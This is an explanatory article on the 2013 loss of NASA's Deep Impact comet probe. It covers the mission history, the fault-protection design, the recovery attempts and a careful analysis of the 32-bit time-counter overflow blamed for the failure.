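# The loss of NASA's Deep Impact spacecraft in 2013 and the time-counter fault blamed for it

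## What was Deep Impact, and how did it look after itself in space?

Deep Impact was a NASA space probe for studying the inside of a comet. It left Earth on 12 January 2005 and that July released a heavy, copper-fronted projectile into the path of comet Tempel 1, then photographed the collision while flying past. The probe worked for another eight years and flew past a second comet in 2010, before controllers lost contact with it in August 2013. Their analysis pointed to a fault in how the onboard software handled time.

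The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, managed the mission. Ball Aerospace & Technologies of Boulder, Colorado, built the spacecraft, and Michael A'Hearn, an astronomer at the University of Maryland, led the science. Deep Impact belonged to NASA's Discovery Program, a series of planetary missions with capped budgets. According to the launch press kit, NASA's *Deep Impact Launch* (2005), the project cost $267 million without the rocket, and only $15 million of that was for mission operations.

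### From six months to eight and a half years

Deep Impact left Earth as two joined spacecraft, an impactor and a flyby spacecraft. The flyby spacecraft, about the size of a sport utility vehicle, carried the 372-kilogram impactor to comet Tempel 1. The impactor then flew by itself on battery power for one day before the comet ran into it at about 10 kilometres per second. The flyby spacecraft relayed the impactor's last pictures and survived. After July 2005, the name Deep Impact refers only to the flyby spacecraft.

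NASA had planned to end the mission on 3 August 2005, thirty days after the impact and less than seven months after launch. But the spacecraft still worked and had fuel. Sixteen days after the impact, according to JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013), the team put it on a course that would take it back past Earth at the end of 2007 and on to another comet. It was mostly dormant in the meantime. A'Hearn (2013) noted in *Mission Status Reports*, the project's running log, that controllers woke it roughly every six months to check its health.

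The team woke the spacecraft for good in September 2007. By then NASA had approved an extended mission, EPOXI, to observe stars with known planets during 2008 and fly past a second comet. Astronomers could not find the first choice, comet Boethin, again in time to plan the route, so the team turned to the backup, Hartley 2, which meant two more years in space. Before NASA agreed, the team had to judge whether the fuel would last, whether any parts would wear out and what the extra flying would cost. NASA accepted that the risks were low, and Deep Impact passed Hartley 2 on 4 November 2010. *Past and Future Comet Missions* (Snodgrass, Feaga and colleagues, 2022) gives the distance as 694 kilometres.

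That left too little fuel to reach any other comet. The team instead used the spacecraft as a remote telescope, observing comet Garradd in early 2012 and comet ISON from January 2013. They also nudged its path towards an asteroid it might have reached in 2020. Money was short, and in July 2012 A'Hearn said the spacecraft had spent the past year "without an official mission" while it waited for a NASA review. Six months later he wrote of continuing on "a small amount of money from NASA". By the summer of 2013 the team was communicating with the spacecraft only about once a week.

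The last contact came on 8 August 2013, almost eight years and seven months after launch. By then, Deep Impact had flown for about fifteen times as long as originally planned.

### Why everything depended on pointing

Deep Impact got its power from a solar array of 7.5 square metres in two wings. The array unfolded after launch and then stayed fixed to the body, so the whole spacecraft had to turn to aim it at the Sun. A flat panel tilted θ away from facing the Sun collects cos θ of the light it would collect face-on. In January 2005, according to the flight log in NASA's *Mission Update* (2005), the normal cruising position put the array 23 degrees off the Sun, which reduces the light by only about 8 per cent. At 60 degrees the panel collects half the light, and edge-on it collects none. A small rechargeable battery supplied power when the array faced away from the Sun, but it relied on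 the array to recharge it.

Radio contact also depended on the spacecraft's orientation. The main antenna was a one-metre dish on a two-axis gimbal, a mount that let it swivel (NASA Planetary Data System, *Deep Impact Radio Science Subsystem*). The dish sent a narrow, strong beam. The gimbal could only turn the dish relative to the body of the spacecraft, so the computers had to know which way the body was facing to aim the beam at Earth. Fixed low-gain antennas covered a wider angle but carried far less data. During the Tempel 1 flyby, the data rate was 200,000 bits per second through the dish, but 10 bits per second through a low-gain antenna while the spacecraft looked back at the comet and could not turn the dish to Earth (Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek, *Deep Impact Comet Encounter*).

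Blankets, radiators and heaters kept the spacecraft's temperature in range, but only in the orientations the designers had allowed for. During the approach to Hartley 2 in 2010, the Sun warmed parts of the spacecraft more than the team had predicted, and controllers switched off the main telescope for a time to cool the radio equipment near it. Losing control of its orientation could also make the spacecraft too cold. According to JPL, a spacecraft in that state loses power as its solar panels turn away from the Sun, and without power its battery and propulsion system freeze.

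Deep Impact needed constant attitude control, the engineers' term for holding an orientation. Spinning keeps a spacecraft's axis steady, but Deep Impact did not spin, so small disturbances would slowly turn it unless it corrected for them. Two star trackers, cameras that recognise star patterns, measured which way it faced, and an inertial sensor measured how fast it was turning. The computers compared these measurements with the intended orientation and corrected any difference. According to Blume's *Deep Impact Mission Design*, reaction wheels did the fine pointing and held the spacecraft's orientation during cruise, while hydrazine thrusters changed its course, stopped fast tumbling and removed the momentum that built up in the wheels. Reaction wheels are heavy discs that turn the spacecraft one way when a motor speeds them up the other way. Both the wheels and the thrusters needed commands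 from a working computer to hold the spacecraft on target.

### From monitor to response

Controllers on Earth could not respond quickly enough to an emergency on Deep Impact. At Tempel 1, a radio signal took more than seven minutes to travel one way, and by 2013 days passed between contacts. The first response therefore had to come from fault protection, the part of the flight software that detects a problem and acts on it without waiting for instructions.

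Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the common pattern for fault protection. A monitor compares a measurement, such as temperature, with a limit that engineers have set. One bad reading may be noise, so the monitor can wait until the number of consecutive bad readings passes a threshold before it requests a response. The response is a list of commands that engineers wrote in advance.

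Deep Impact used a more elaborate version, which Barltrop, Levison and Kan (2006), in *Methodology for Designing Fault-Protection Software*, describe. It had these steps:

1. A monitor forms a raw opinion about a reading, which then settles into one of three values: acceptable, unacceptable or no opinion.
2. An unacceptable opinion can raise a symptom, a record that a particular thing looks wrong.
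3. The software looks up which alarm the symptom belongs to. An alarm is the software's name for the fault itself.
4. The alarm leads to a response. Early tiers of the response try a local repair, step by step, and later tiers act on the whole spacecraft.

Before a recovery action could run, it also had to pass a series of checks on timing, the urgency of the fault, the availability of spare hardware and the number of times the software had already tried.

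Barltrop and Kan (2005), in *How Much Fault Protection is Enough*, count 49 monitors, 921 symptoms, 667 alarms and 39 responses in the fault protection across the flyby spacecraft and the impactor. On average, one monitor could raise about 19 symptoms, and about 17 alarms shared each response. The spacecraft could distinguish many faults but had relatively few ways to respond to them. Barltrop and Kan thought it debatable whether this was enough protection, or easy enough to operate. Razermera Mamy (2005), in *UO Research Protects Space Vessel*, recounts that a team from the University of Oregon and JPL had also applied formal verification, a mathematical check of a design, to the fault protection before the encounter.

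The broadest response is safe mode. The spacecraft shuts down all nonessential systems, drops the command sequence it was running, turns to an orientation that keeps it powered and at a tolerable temperature, and waits for instructions over a simple radio link. This gives people time to work out what went wrong but does not fix the fault, and it works only if the computers can still hold the spacecraft steady.

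Morgan writes that designers of JPL fault protection assume only one fault happens at a time, and do not normally require the software to guard against errors in the spacecraft's own design, including software errors. Designers also make responses disable themselves after their final step, because a false alarm that never clears could otherwise set off the same response again and again. Morgan names one exception, the routine for a spacecraft that has stopped receiving commands. It keeps trying different radio units and orientations until a command gets through.

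### Fault protection at work in flight

Deep Impact entered safe mode soon after it separated from its rocket on launch day and was out again by the following day, according to JPL's *Deep Impact Mission Status Report* (2005). Space.com's *NASA's Comet Probe in Safe-Mode, But Healthy, After Launch* reports that the hardware was fine and that the likely trigger was a temperature limit engineers had set too low for heaters in the propulsion system.

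A real disturbance came a week later, on 20 January 2005, when a solar flare of class X7, in the most powerful category, blinded the star trackers. Without them, the error in the spacecraft's estimate of its orientation grew until it triggered the attitude-error response. The log in NASA's *Mission Update* records that the software switched attitude control to the thrusters and turned the spacecraft's Y axis to the Sun. The solar array faces along that axis, so the manoeuvre secured the power supply first. The flight team spent the next day preparing a recovery, then commanded the spacecraft back to its cruising position, reactivated the dish and downloaded the stored data. Full recovery took about 45 hours from the start of safe mode.

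Deep Impact went into safe mode again on 17 February 2008, early in EPOXI. Controllers believed that a reaction wheel had become slightly warmer than the fault protection allowed. This time the team took twelve days to bring the spacecraft out of safe mode, and A'Hearn explained that there was no rush because it was healthy and safe. In all these cases, the software stabilised the spacecraft and people on the ground diagnosed the problem, as intended.

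Wissler and colleagues had safe mode disabled for the last two hours before the Tempel 1 impact, because entering it then would have lost the mission its only chance at the pictures. Seven minutes before impact they also disabled every system-level response, leaving only basic hardware protection and processor reboots. The spacecraft had a second computer in reserve, but cost cuts had affected the link between the two. If the spacecraft had switched computers during the encounter, people on Earth would have had to set it up again and restart its sequence.

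### Clocks, time tags and overflow

Much of this work relied on the onboard clock. Some command sequences ran at set clock times and others at set intervals after an earlier event. During the approach to Tempel 1, the navigation software took a picture every 15 seconds and stored it with the camera's direction and a time tag, a number that records when something happened, in this case the exposure. It then worked out the spacecraft's path from the last twenty minutes of pictures. A picture with the wrong time tag would have given the wrong position for the comet.

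Reading a time tag requires knowing its epoch, the moment from which the clock counts. If somebody starts a stopwatch at noon on Monday, a reading of 90 minutes means half past one that afternoon. A spacecraft clock also counts seconds or fractions of a second from a date its designers chose.

The count has to fit into a fixed amount of computer memory, which can cause trouble when the count grows too large. An old car odometer with five wheels goes from 99,999 to 00000 after one more mile because it has no room for a sixth digit. Engineers call this overflow, or rollover. Computers count in binary digits, or bits, and a counter with eight bits can hold 256 values, from 0 to 255. In binary, 255 is 11111111. Adding one gives 100000000, which needs nine bits, so the counter keeps only the last eight and reads zero.

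Overflow is harmless if the programmers have allowed for it. Suppose a program stores a time tag of 250 from an 8-bit clock and compares it with a reading taken nine ticks later, when the clock has rolled over to 3. Plain subtraction gives 3 − 250 = −247, so the newer reading seems to come from long before the older one, and a check for whether a reading is out of date can give the wrong answer. If the program adds 256 whenever the result is negative, it gets 9, which is correct. Programs with and without this correction behave identically until the clock rolls over.

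The date of a rollover is also easy to calculate. A counter with *n* bits that starts from zero at its epoch and advances once every *t* seconds overflows after 2ⁿ × *t* seconds. An 8-bit counter of hours lasts ten days and sixteen hours. Each additional bit doubles the time, so a 32-bit counter can run for years before it returns to zero.

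## How was contact lost, and why could it not be restored?

In early July 2013, Deep Impact and its instruments were in excellent health, according to the science team's page, NASA's *Science Results*. The team was about to begin a second round of observations of comet ISON, which would pass very close to the Sun that November. By mid-August the spacecraft had stopped communicating, and contact was never restored.

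### August and September 2013

Controllers last communicated with Deep Impact on 8 August. NASA's archived temperature record from 59 sensors on the instruments and solar wings also ends that day (PDS Small Bodies Node, *EPOXI Spacecraft Instrument Temperatures v3.0*).

The team contacted the spacecraft only about once a week, so nobody saw the failure happen. A'Hearn placed it between 11 and 14 August. Based on the silence alone, it could have happened any time after the session on 8 August, so the 11 August limit probably came from the team's diagnosis. A'Hearn later told Vergano (2013), in *NASA Declares End to Deep Impact Comet Mission*, that the fault-protection software would have misread any date after 11 August.

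The team did not settle on a cause, an overflow in the onboard time, until 30 August. According to Lakdawalla (2013), in *Deep Impact in trouble*, A'Hearn's first public notice was dated 3 September but posted on the mission website the next morning. In five sentences, A'Hearn gave the dates and said that the team had found the cause, which he did not name, and was working out how to recover communication.

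On 5 September, Ron Cowen reported in *NASA's Deep Impact spacecraft is spinning out of control* (2013), a post on *Nature*'s news blog, that recent commands to put the spacecraft into hibernation had failed. According to JPL's 10 September status report, *Team Attempts to Restore Communications* (2013), controllers now suspected that the computers were rebooting continuously, and they intended to keep sending commands.

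The team gave up on Monday 16 September. By then, A'Hearn wrote, it saw "no other plausible scenarios" for regaining control, and it recommended that NASA declare the mission lost. NASA announced the loss publicly on Friday 20 September, 43 days after the last contact. JPL dated its release that day, and both Vergano and Clark (2013), in *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission*, reported a Friday announcement. A'Hearn's log gives the date as Thursday 19 September. A'Hearn may have been thinking of an internal NASA decision the day before the announcement, or may have misremembered the day.

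### From a rebooting computer to a frozen spacecraft

In its status report, JPL wrote that controllers "postulate" that the computers were stuck in a reboot loop, and it qualified the rest of its explanation with "if this is the case". No data arrived from the spacecraft after 8 August, so nobody could confirm any step of that explanation. However, each step follows from the way Deep Impact was built.

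A computer that keeps restarting cannot control the spacecraft's attitude. JPL said the computers would stop commanding the thrusters to fire, and the reaction wheels needed commands too. Any slight rotation the spacecraft had at that moment would then continue, and sunlight pressing unevenly on its surfaces would gradually change that rotation. For example, a spacecraft rotating at one thousandth of a degree per second turns 3.6 degrees an hour. If that rotation tilted a solar panel that began by facing the Sun squarely, the panel would be edge-on after 25 hours and collect no light.

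The drift would also disrupt the radio link, because the main dish would turn away from Earth with no computer to steer it. One of the low-gain antennas might still have faced Earth some or all of the time, but the controllers could not tell which one or when.

Next, as the solar array turned away from the Sun, the battery would run down and the heaters would stop. Finally, according to JPL's last release, the battery and propulsion system would freeze. Hydrazine, the propellant, freezes at about 2 °C, so a spacecraft has to keep its tanks and fuel lines warm.

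The cold could make the loss permanent. A drifting spacecraft may well turn its panels back to the Sun at some point, and its computers might then restart. But with a ruined battery and frozen fuel lines, it could not store power or use its thrusters to keep its panels facing the Sun. According to Cowen's story, as republished by HuffPost, A'Hearn believed nobody could revive Deep Impact once its batteries were dead.

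### Trying to command a silent spacecraft

Hibernation was sensible to try first. Cowen uses the word to mean safe mode, which would have protected the power supply while the engineers worked on the rest of the problem. But safe mode depends on the flight software, and it had worked in 2005 and 2008 because the computers kept running. A computer in a reboot loop could not carry it out, so if the diagnosis was right, it is not surprising that these commands failed.

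The team then tried to bypass the software. A'Hearn wrote that the team spent "considerable effort transmitting low-level hardware commands" before giving up. He did not list the commands, but engineers generally use the term for instructions that a spacecraft's electronics carry out directly, such as switching a unit on or off, without a program interpreting them first. Such commands had a better chance than ordinary ones because they might work even if the main computer never finished starting up, but the spacecraft's radio receiver still needed power to pick them up.

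Deep Impact had one steerable high-gain antenna and two low-gain antennas (Clark, 2013, *NASA's plucky Deep Impact probe feared lost*). To send a signal, the team first had to work out the spacecraft's most likely orientation and then decide which type of antenna to target, according to HuffPost. The high-gain antenna could pick up a much weaker signal, but only if it pointed at Earth, while a low-gain antenna needed a stronger or slower signal.

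The controllers could try to reach Deep Impact only once every few days, according to Sky & Telescope (2013). They sent their commands through the Deep Space Network, the large radio dishes around the world that NASA uses for all its distant spacecraft.

Controllers heard nothing after each attempt and could learn very little from the silence. The signal might have missed the spacecraft's antenna, or arrived while the computer was restarting or just before the next restart erased whatever it had begun to do. A command could even have worked for a while, with the spacecraft sending its reply in the wrong direction. Whether the computer ever ran long enough to carry out an ordinary command depends on the length of each reboot cycle, which neither JPL's two releases nor A'Hearn's log gives.

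The team also did not know how much time it had. According to the estimate in the HuffPost text, the batteries could last a few months if the panels caught partial sunlight, but only a few days if they faced away from the Sun. A'Hearn told Wall (2013) in an email, quoted in *NASA Loses Contact With Comet-Hunting Deep Impact Spacecraft*, that it might already be too late or there might be "another month or more". If the panels had turned away soon after the failure, the batteries would have died well before 30 August, before anyone knew what was wrong with the spacecraft, and none of the commands sent in September could have made a difference.

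A NASA team had rescued a spacecraft from a reboot loop before. In January 2004 the Mars rover Spirit began restarting repeatedly because of a problem with its flash memory, the kind that keeps its contents when the power is off. According to *Still no contact with Deep Impact* (Lakdawalla, 2013), Glenn Reeves, a software architect on that mission, had responded to trouble during tests on Earth by building in a command to start the computer without using the flash memory. Controllers sent that command, and it worked. Lakdawalla doubted that the two faults had anything in common and thought the odds of a similar way out for Deep Impact were low, though not zero. Spirit also had the advantage of standing on the ground, where it could not drift out of position while its computer restarted.

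### Was the spacecraft spinning?

The headline on Cowen's story said that Deep Impact was spinning out of control, and the text attributed this to A'Hearn without quoting him. Wall repeated the claim but added "apparently", and Live Science's *NASA's Deep Impact Comet Probe May Be Spinning Out of Control* presented it as a possibility.

Five days after Cowen's story, A'Hearn told Clark, "Since we don't have communication, we don't know whether it is tumbling or not." He agreed that the team had no control of the spacecraft, so it might be tumbling. This is better evidence than the earlier paraphrase because it gives A'Hearn's own words. It also fits the situation, since a spacecraft can be out of control but hardly turning, and the team had no measurements to distinguish a tumble from a slow drift.

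On the day of NASA's announcement, Universe Today's *An Unexpected Ending for Deep Impact* described the spacecraft as spinning out of control through the solar system. The article drew on NASA's release, which said only that the fault could have led to a loss of control over the spacecraft's orientation. Seradata, a database of launches and satellites, reported that Deep Impact fell into a spin after a software upload. Neither A'Hearn's log nor JPL's releases mention an upload in August, and the fault the team diagnosed could have occurred without one.

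The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA declares its Deep Impact Probe finished* (2013) made a different mistake when it reported that the spacecraft would orbit the Sun until it ran out of fuel. Staying in orbit takes no fuel, so Deep Impact will keep circling the Sun whether or not anything on board still works.

### The missing observations of comet ISON

A'Hearn began the notice of 3 September, "We have not received any of our expected observations of comet ISON". That could mean the spacecraft had taken pictures but failed to send them, or had never taken them. Universe Today's *No Images of Comet ISON from Deep Impact/EPOXI Spacecraft* allowed for both possibilities.

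Later reports disagreed about whether Deep Impact had collected any ISON data. Clark wrote on 10 September, citing A'Hearn, that the spacecraft had been storing the data on board before sending it to Earth, so the team had recovered none of it. A day later Sky & Telescope, also citing A'Hearn, reported that observing had not begun by the last contact on 8 August, for reasons unrelated to the fault. The observing sequence would have started on 14 August.

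The second account is more likely to be right because it gives a specific start date and agrees with the team's own schedule, NASA's *Observation windows for potential cometary targets of the DI spacecraft*, which lists "No observations" for both of ISON's summer windows. Clark may have mistaken a description of the usual procedure for an account of that summer's events. Deep Impact normally stored its observations first, and NASA says the spacecraft could take pictures for up to six days before filling its storage.

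Some older data may still have been on board. Lakdawalla (2014), in *Deep Impact's last images*, wrote that the spacecraft had observed ISON throughout the first half of 2013 and was slowly returning the data when it failed. "Throughout" seems too broad, since the schedule shows ISON observations only from January to March. But according to the schedule, the team could download only a limited amount, so some of the data from those months could still have been waiting in August. The last images to reach Earth were taken in March.

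JPL said in its final release that Deep Impact had collected early images of ISON in June. But the schedule has no ISON window in June, and the archived set described in NASA's *EPOXI C/ISON (2012 S1)* runs from 17 January to 6 March. "June" may be a mistake for January, when the spacecraft took its first pictures of the comet.

The summer observations would have been hard to replace. Deep Impact was generally on the far side of the Sun from Earth, as A'Hearn had explained in January, so it could watch comets when telescopes on Earth could not. It could also measure water, carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide together in infrared light. It could have observed ISON in infrared until 16 August, so a start on the 14th would have left just enough time for a typical run of about 18 hours. It could have taken ordinary images until 12 September.

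The team had listed two more periods for observing ISON in 2014, in case it survived its pass by the Sun. The comet broke apart in November 2013, so the summer of 2013 was Deep Impact's last opportunity to study it. The schedule also included possible observations of seven other comets, the last in April 2016.

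## What was the time-counter fault, and how sure is the diagnosis?

The team blamed a time value that had grown too large for the memory set aside for it. The public explanation rests on a cautiously worded sentence in a press release, a few remarks by A'Hearn and a line in later scientific papers. Within days of NASA's announcement, people outside the mission had also worked out which kind of counter would run out on the right date.

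### What the team said

JPL said in its final release that the exact cause of the loss was unknown. Analysis had uncovered only a "potential problem with computer time tagging". The release does not mention an overflow or give a date for the fault.

A'Hearn went further in his notice of 3 September 2013, which said that the team had "determined" the cause. A week later he told Spaceflight Now that flying for years past the design lifetime had caused "an overflow in the on-board time", which made the computer reboot continuously. Speaking to Vergano, he compared the fault to the Y2K problem, the worry in the 1990s that programs storing only two digits of the year would mistake 2000 for 1900. He said that some software "didn't roll over the calendar date correctly" and so misread dates after 11 August.

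JPL's "not known" and A'Hearn's "determined" may both be fair. Engineers could find a defect by studying the software on Earth, but they needed data from the spacecraft to prove that the defect had disabled it, and they received none. Later accounts often omit this distinction. Generalist Academy's *Space probe software bug* (2021), for example, opens by attributing the loss to "a single software bug".

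The most specific account from people close to the mission came years later. Snodgrass and colleagues write that the computer entered an endless fault-protection loop because a 64-bit time stamp did not fit when converted to a 32-bit value. They credit this explanation to a 2017 paper on comet ISON by Farnham, Kelley, A'Hearn and colleagues, so it also goes back to the science team. They do not give the unit of time or the epoch.

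The 64-bit time stamp could count tenths of a second for 58 billion years before running out, but the shorter copy cannot hold a number above 4,294,967,295. When the count reaches the next number, 2³², a copy that keeps only the last 32 bits rolls over to zero. In some programming languages, the program stops with an error instead. Either outcome could lead to a reboot, and Snodgrass and colleagues do not specify which occurred.

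### The outsiders' sum

On 22 September 2013 a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the question to a mailing list on time zones in computing. Eggert (2013), in *Deep Impact*, asked which timescale wraps around on 11 August 2013. The next day Wallace (2013), in *Deep Impact*, passed on an answer from the discussion site Reddit, which he called a guess. If the software counted tenths of a second from midnight at the start of 1 January 2000, a 32-bit count would run out on that very day:

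2³² × 0.1 s = 429,496,729.6 s = 4,971 days, 38 minutes and 49.6 seconds

Counting 4,971 days from 1 January 2000 leads to 11 August 2013, so the overflow would come at 00:38:49.6 that morning.

The match is striking, but whoever made the guess already knew the date and could choose the unit, the epoch and the number of bits to fit it. Some of those choices can be checked against the spacecraft's clock.

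### What the clock records show

Brian Carcich, who worked at the mission's science data centre, documented the spacecraft's clock for researchers who needed exact times for their pictures. His *Deep Impact Spacecraft Clock Correlation* (2006) reports that engineers set the clock shortly before launch to the number of seconds since noon on 1 January 2000, a standard reference time in astronomy. It then lost about one second a day.

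Both statements can be checked against the collision with Tempel 1. The flash appeared in the pictures when the clock read 173,727,702, and Carcich matched that reading to 05:44:34 Universal Time (UTC) on 4 July 2005. By then 173,727,874 seconds had passed since noon on 1 January 2000, so the clock was 172 seconds slow 173 days after launch. If it had counted from midnight, it would have been wrong by half a day.

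So the Reddit sum probably has the right day but the wrong hour. Starting from noon moves the overflow to about 12:39 UTC on 11 August. A slow clock also reaches its limit late. If this one lost exactly one second a day for the 3,133 days after launch, it was about 52 minutes behind, and the overflow came at about 13:31. This assumes that nobody reset the clock during those years and that the faulty time value came from it and shared its epoch, and it ignores three leap seconds. The clock's rate varied with temperature, so the minutes are approximate, but only a far larger error would move the overflow to another day.

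The clock's main counter cannot have been the one that overflowed. *Deep Impact/EPOXI Spacecraft Clock* (Carcich, 2011) describes two linked hardware counters. One counted microseconds up to 999,999, then returned to zero and added one to the other, a 32-bit counter of whole seconds. A 32-bit seconds counter takes 136 years to overflow, and by August 2013 this one had used a tenth of its range. If a 32-bit time value overflowed that month, it must have been a separate one that counted in steps shorter than a second.

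The flight software converted the clock's time into other formats. Picture files held the seconds and the top 16 bits of the microsecond count, while routine attitude records kept only the top eight bits of that count. More frequent attitude records stored the time as a single number of seconds, with a fraction precise to the microsecond. That takes about 49 bits, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the software almost certainly handled some times as 64-bit values. None of these formats stored time as a count of tenths of a second. But they were used for data sent to Earth, and the fault protection may have used another format internally.

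A typing error in one of the flight software's time conversions selected the wrong bits of the microsecond counter for the messages that compared the spacecraft's clock with time on Earth. Early in the mission, this left the comparison uncertain by about a second. The error was harmless and had no known connection with the loss, but it shows that a mistake in converting time could get into the flight software.

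### Which counters fit the date?

The counter's format cannot be determined from the date alone. A signed counter uses one bit for a plus or minus sign, so it reaches only half as high as an unsigned one. A signed 32-bit count of fifths of a second has half as many ticks as an unsigned count of tenths, but each tick lasts twice as long, so both end at the same moment. Other combinations do not match the date. The table assumes that the clock kept perfect time.

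| 32-bit counter | Counts from | Overflows | Fits the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenths of a second, unsigned | Midnight, 1 January 2000 | 11 August 2013, 00:39 | Yes |
| Tenths of a second, unsigned | Noon, 1 January 2000 | 11 August 2013, 12:39 | Yes |
| Fifths of a second, signed | Noon, 1 January 2000 | 11 August 2013, 12:39 | Yes |
| Tenths of a second, signed | Noon, 1 January 2000 | October 2006 | No, the spacecraft flew on |
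| Tenths of a second, unsigned | Launch, 12 January 2005 | August 2018 | No, five years too late |
| Whole seconds, unsigned | Noon, 1 January 2000 | February 2136 | No |
| Milliseconds, unsigned | The last reboot | 49.7 days after that reboot | No, a reboot clears it |

Eggert had suggested two of the candidates that fail, a count of tenths of a second since the mission began and a count of milliseconds since the last reboot. The millisecond count could have caused one restart, but the restart would have reset it to zero, and the next overflow would not have come for another seven weeks.

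Calculating the tick length from the overflow date shows why a tenth of a second is such a good candidate. If an unsigned 32-bit counter started at noon on 1 January 2000 and overflowed at some time on 11 August 2013, each tick must have lasted between 0.09999 and 0.10001 seconds. The result did not have to be a round number. Two other common starting dates give tick lengths that programmers would be unlikely to choose: about 0.320 seconds when counting from the start of 1970, as many computers do, and about 0.247 seconds when counting from January 1980, as the GPS satellites do.

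The epoch comes from the clock records and the counter's 32-bit size comes from Snodgrass and colleagues, so only the unit in the Reddit guess lacks a source. The unit is very probably a tenth of a second, though a signed count of fifths of a second is a less natural alternative.

### How an overflow could cause endless reboots

Deep Impact's fault protection included timing checks, described by Barltrop and colleagues, that depended on comparing times. Nobody has published the comparison that failed, so the following examples show only how such code can go wrong.

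Suppose a program counts tenths of a second in 32 bits and must act once the count passes a deadline of 4,294,967,294. The program starts waiting at 4,294,967,290, and ten ticks later the counter has rolled over to 4. When the program compares the current time with the deadline, 4 is smaller than 4,294,967,294, so it doesn't act and could wait another 13.6 years.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the program sets a deadline ten ticks after 4,294,967,290, the deadline rolls over to 4. At the next tick the counter reads 4,294,967,291, which is larger than 4, so the program treats the deadline as passed after one tick instead of ten.

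Unsigned subtraction avoids both errors because it makes the same correction as adding 256 did for the 8-bit clock. In 32-bit arithmetic, 4 − 4,294,967,290 gives 10. The program can then compare those ten ticks with the intended wait.

However, a plain rollover like this causes trouble only briefly. Once the present time and the deadline both fall after the rollover, both are small numbers and the comparison works again. A restart that discarded the old time tags might also fix the problem, so an endless loop of restarts would require an error that persists.

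Mixing 64-bit and 32-bit times would produce a lasting error. Suppose the software takes a reading at tick 4,294,967,300 and stores its time tag in 32 bits, which leaves 4. It then compares that tag with the full 64-bit time. The difference is 4,294,967,296 ticks, so a reading taken a moment ago appears to be 13.6 years old. Every later reading has the same error. This would fit A'Hearn's remark that the software would misread any date after 11 August, and it would explain why the problem persisted.

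Rebooting would not help either if the hardware clock that supplied the date kept its value. A reboot clears the computer's working memory and restarts its programs, but the restarted software would read the same date, make the same conversion and fail again. If the reboot had set the clock to zero, the software would have taken the date for 1 January 2000 and run normally. The diagnosis of an endless loop therefore assumes that the clock kept its value through the reboot.

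A second computer offers little protection against this kind of fault. Each of Deep Impact's two control computers had its own clock, according to NAIF's *SCL-Kernel Information* (2011), a guide from the JPL group that archives spacecraft timing data. A spare helps when a part breaks, because the same part in the other unit probably still works. But if both computers ran the same software and both clocks held roughly the same date, the spare would have had the same fault as soon as it took over.

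### How strong is the case?

The timing is good evidence that the overflow caused the loss. Deep Impact had been flying for almost 450 weeks when controllers last heard from it, and the overflow happened within the following week. If an unrelated failure had been equally likely in any week up to then, the chance of it happening in that week would have been roughly 1 in 450. The true chance is higher because old spacecraft fail more often than young ones, but a coincidence would still be surprising.

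This argument works only if the team got the date of 11 August from the software. They almost certainly did, because a 32-bit count of tenths of a second reaches its limit on exactly that day, and they could not have identified that day from the spacecraft's silence alone.

Further documents could make this inference firmer. The relevant flight code would show the unit, the epoch and the faulty conversion. An anomaly report, the engineers' formal record of a failure, would show which other causes they considered and why they rejected them.

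The third is the record of a ground test. In June 2010 A'Hearn wrote that both JPL and Ball had testbeds, simulators on which the team rehearsed the Hartley 2 observations. Engineers could have set the clock on one of these to a few minutes before the overflow and watched whether the computer began to reboot. They may have done so before 30 August 2013, when the team settled on a cause, but A'Hearn did not describe in his notices how the team reached that conclusion.

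None of the three appears to be public. NASA's published lessons from its missions include an entry on this spacecraft, *Deep Impact Reiterates the Need for Peer Review and Contractor Oversight* (2005). It was written eight years before the loss and concerns a heater protection circuit that failed to detect an excessive current during a ground test.

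## Why did the fault stay hidden, and what would have caught it?

The counter that probably ran out in August 2013 was far from its limit when engineers tested the software. If it counted tenths of a second from noon on 1 January 2000, it had used 37 per cent of its 32-bit range at launch and would have used 41 per cent by 3 August 2005, when NASA planned to end the mission. Engineers could have simulated every day of the planned mission without triggering the fault.

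The fault also gave no warning during eight years of flight. A number below 2³² fits in 32 bits, so the upper half of a 64-bit time stamp holds only zeros, and the software loses nothing by dropping it. Every conversion would have been correct until the overflow, so the team had no slightly wrong times or occasional errors to investigate.

### A late and hurried development

Rick Grammier, who became project manager in January 2004, later described the project's state in NASA's *ASK Magazine*. The launch had already been delayed a year, largely because the avionics (the onboard electronics and their software) were late. The project was so far over budget that NASA might cancel it, and if it missed the next launch date, it would have to wait five and a half years for comet Tempel 1 to return. With one year left before launch, the avionics were still unfinished and testing of the complete system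 had not begun.

The contractor had plenty of experience with Earth orbiters but little with deep space. Grammier gave fault protection as an example of the difference. An Earth orbiter may enter safe mode when something goes wrong, while a planetary spacecraft first tries to diagnose and repair the fault. The contractor also understood the importance of testing each component, but not of testing them all together. Independent checks on the work had been "eviscerated", in Grammier's word, and nobody had acted on the recommendations of a recent audit.

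Grammier brought in experts to carry out those recommendations, held management reviews weekly instead of monthly, and put JPL and contractor staff in the same teams. Deep Impact still had not passed a simulated comet encounter when it launched. The team finished its tests and contingency plans during the flight.

Grammier does not mention the time fault, and no source traces it to these troubles. A hurried project may leave more errors in its code, but a well-run one would probably have missed this error in testing too. The launch delay cut the cruise to Tempel 1 from eighteen months to six, but both schedules put the encounter in July 2005, so neither gave anyone a reason to test later dates. The weakened checks could still have mattered, because an independent reviewer reading the code might have questioned why it reduced a 64-bit time to 32 bits.

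### What the model checking covered

The fault protection did get one unusually rigorous check through model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model can reach and looks for any that breaks a stated requirement. *Model-checking for validation of a fault protection system* (Feather, Fickas and Razermera-Mamy, 2001) describes this work, which modelled a general-purpose fault-protection engine and the spacecraft around it. The design was easier to translate into a model because the designers had specified both the engine and its responses as state machines, which are diagrams of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them.

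The paper's abstract says that the team checked "key requirements" but does not list them, report any errors found, or mention how the model represented time. Razermera Mamy later wrote that the model checker used exactly the state machine that appeared in the code. Checking that state machine would cover the engine's logic, but not necessarily the routines that supplied it with times.

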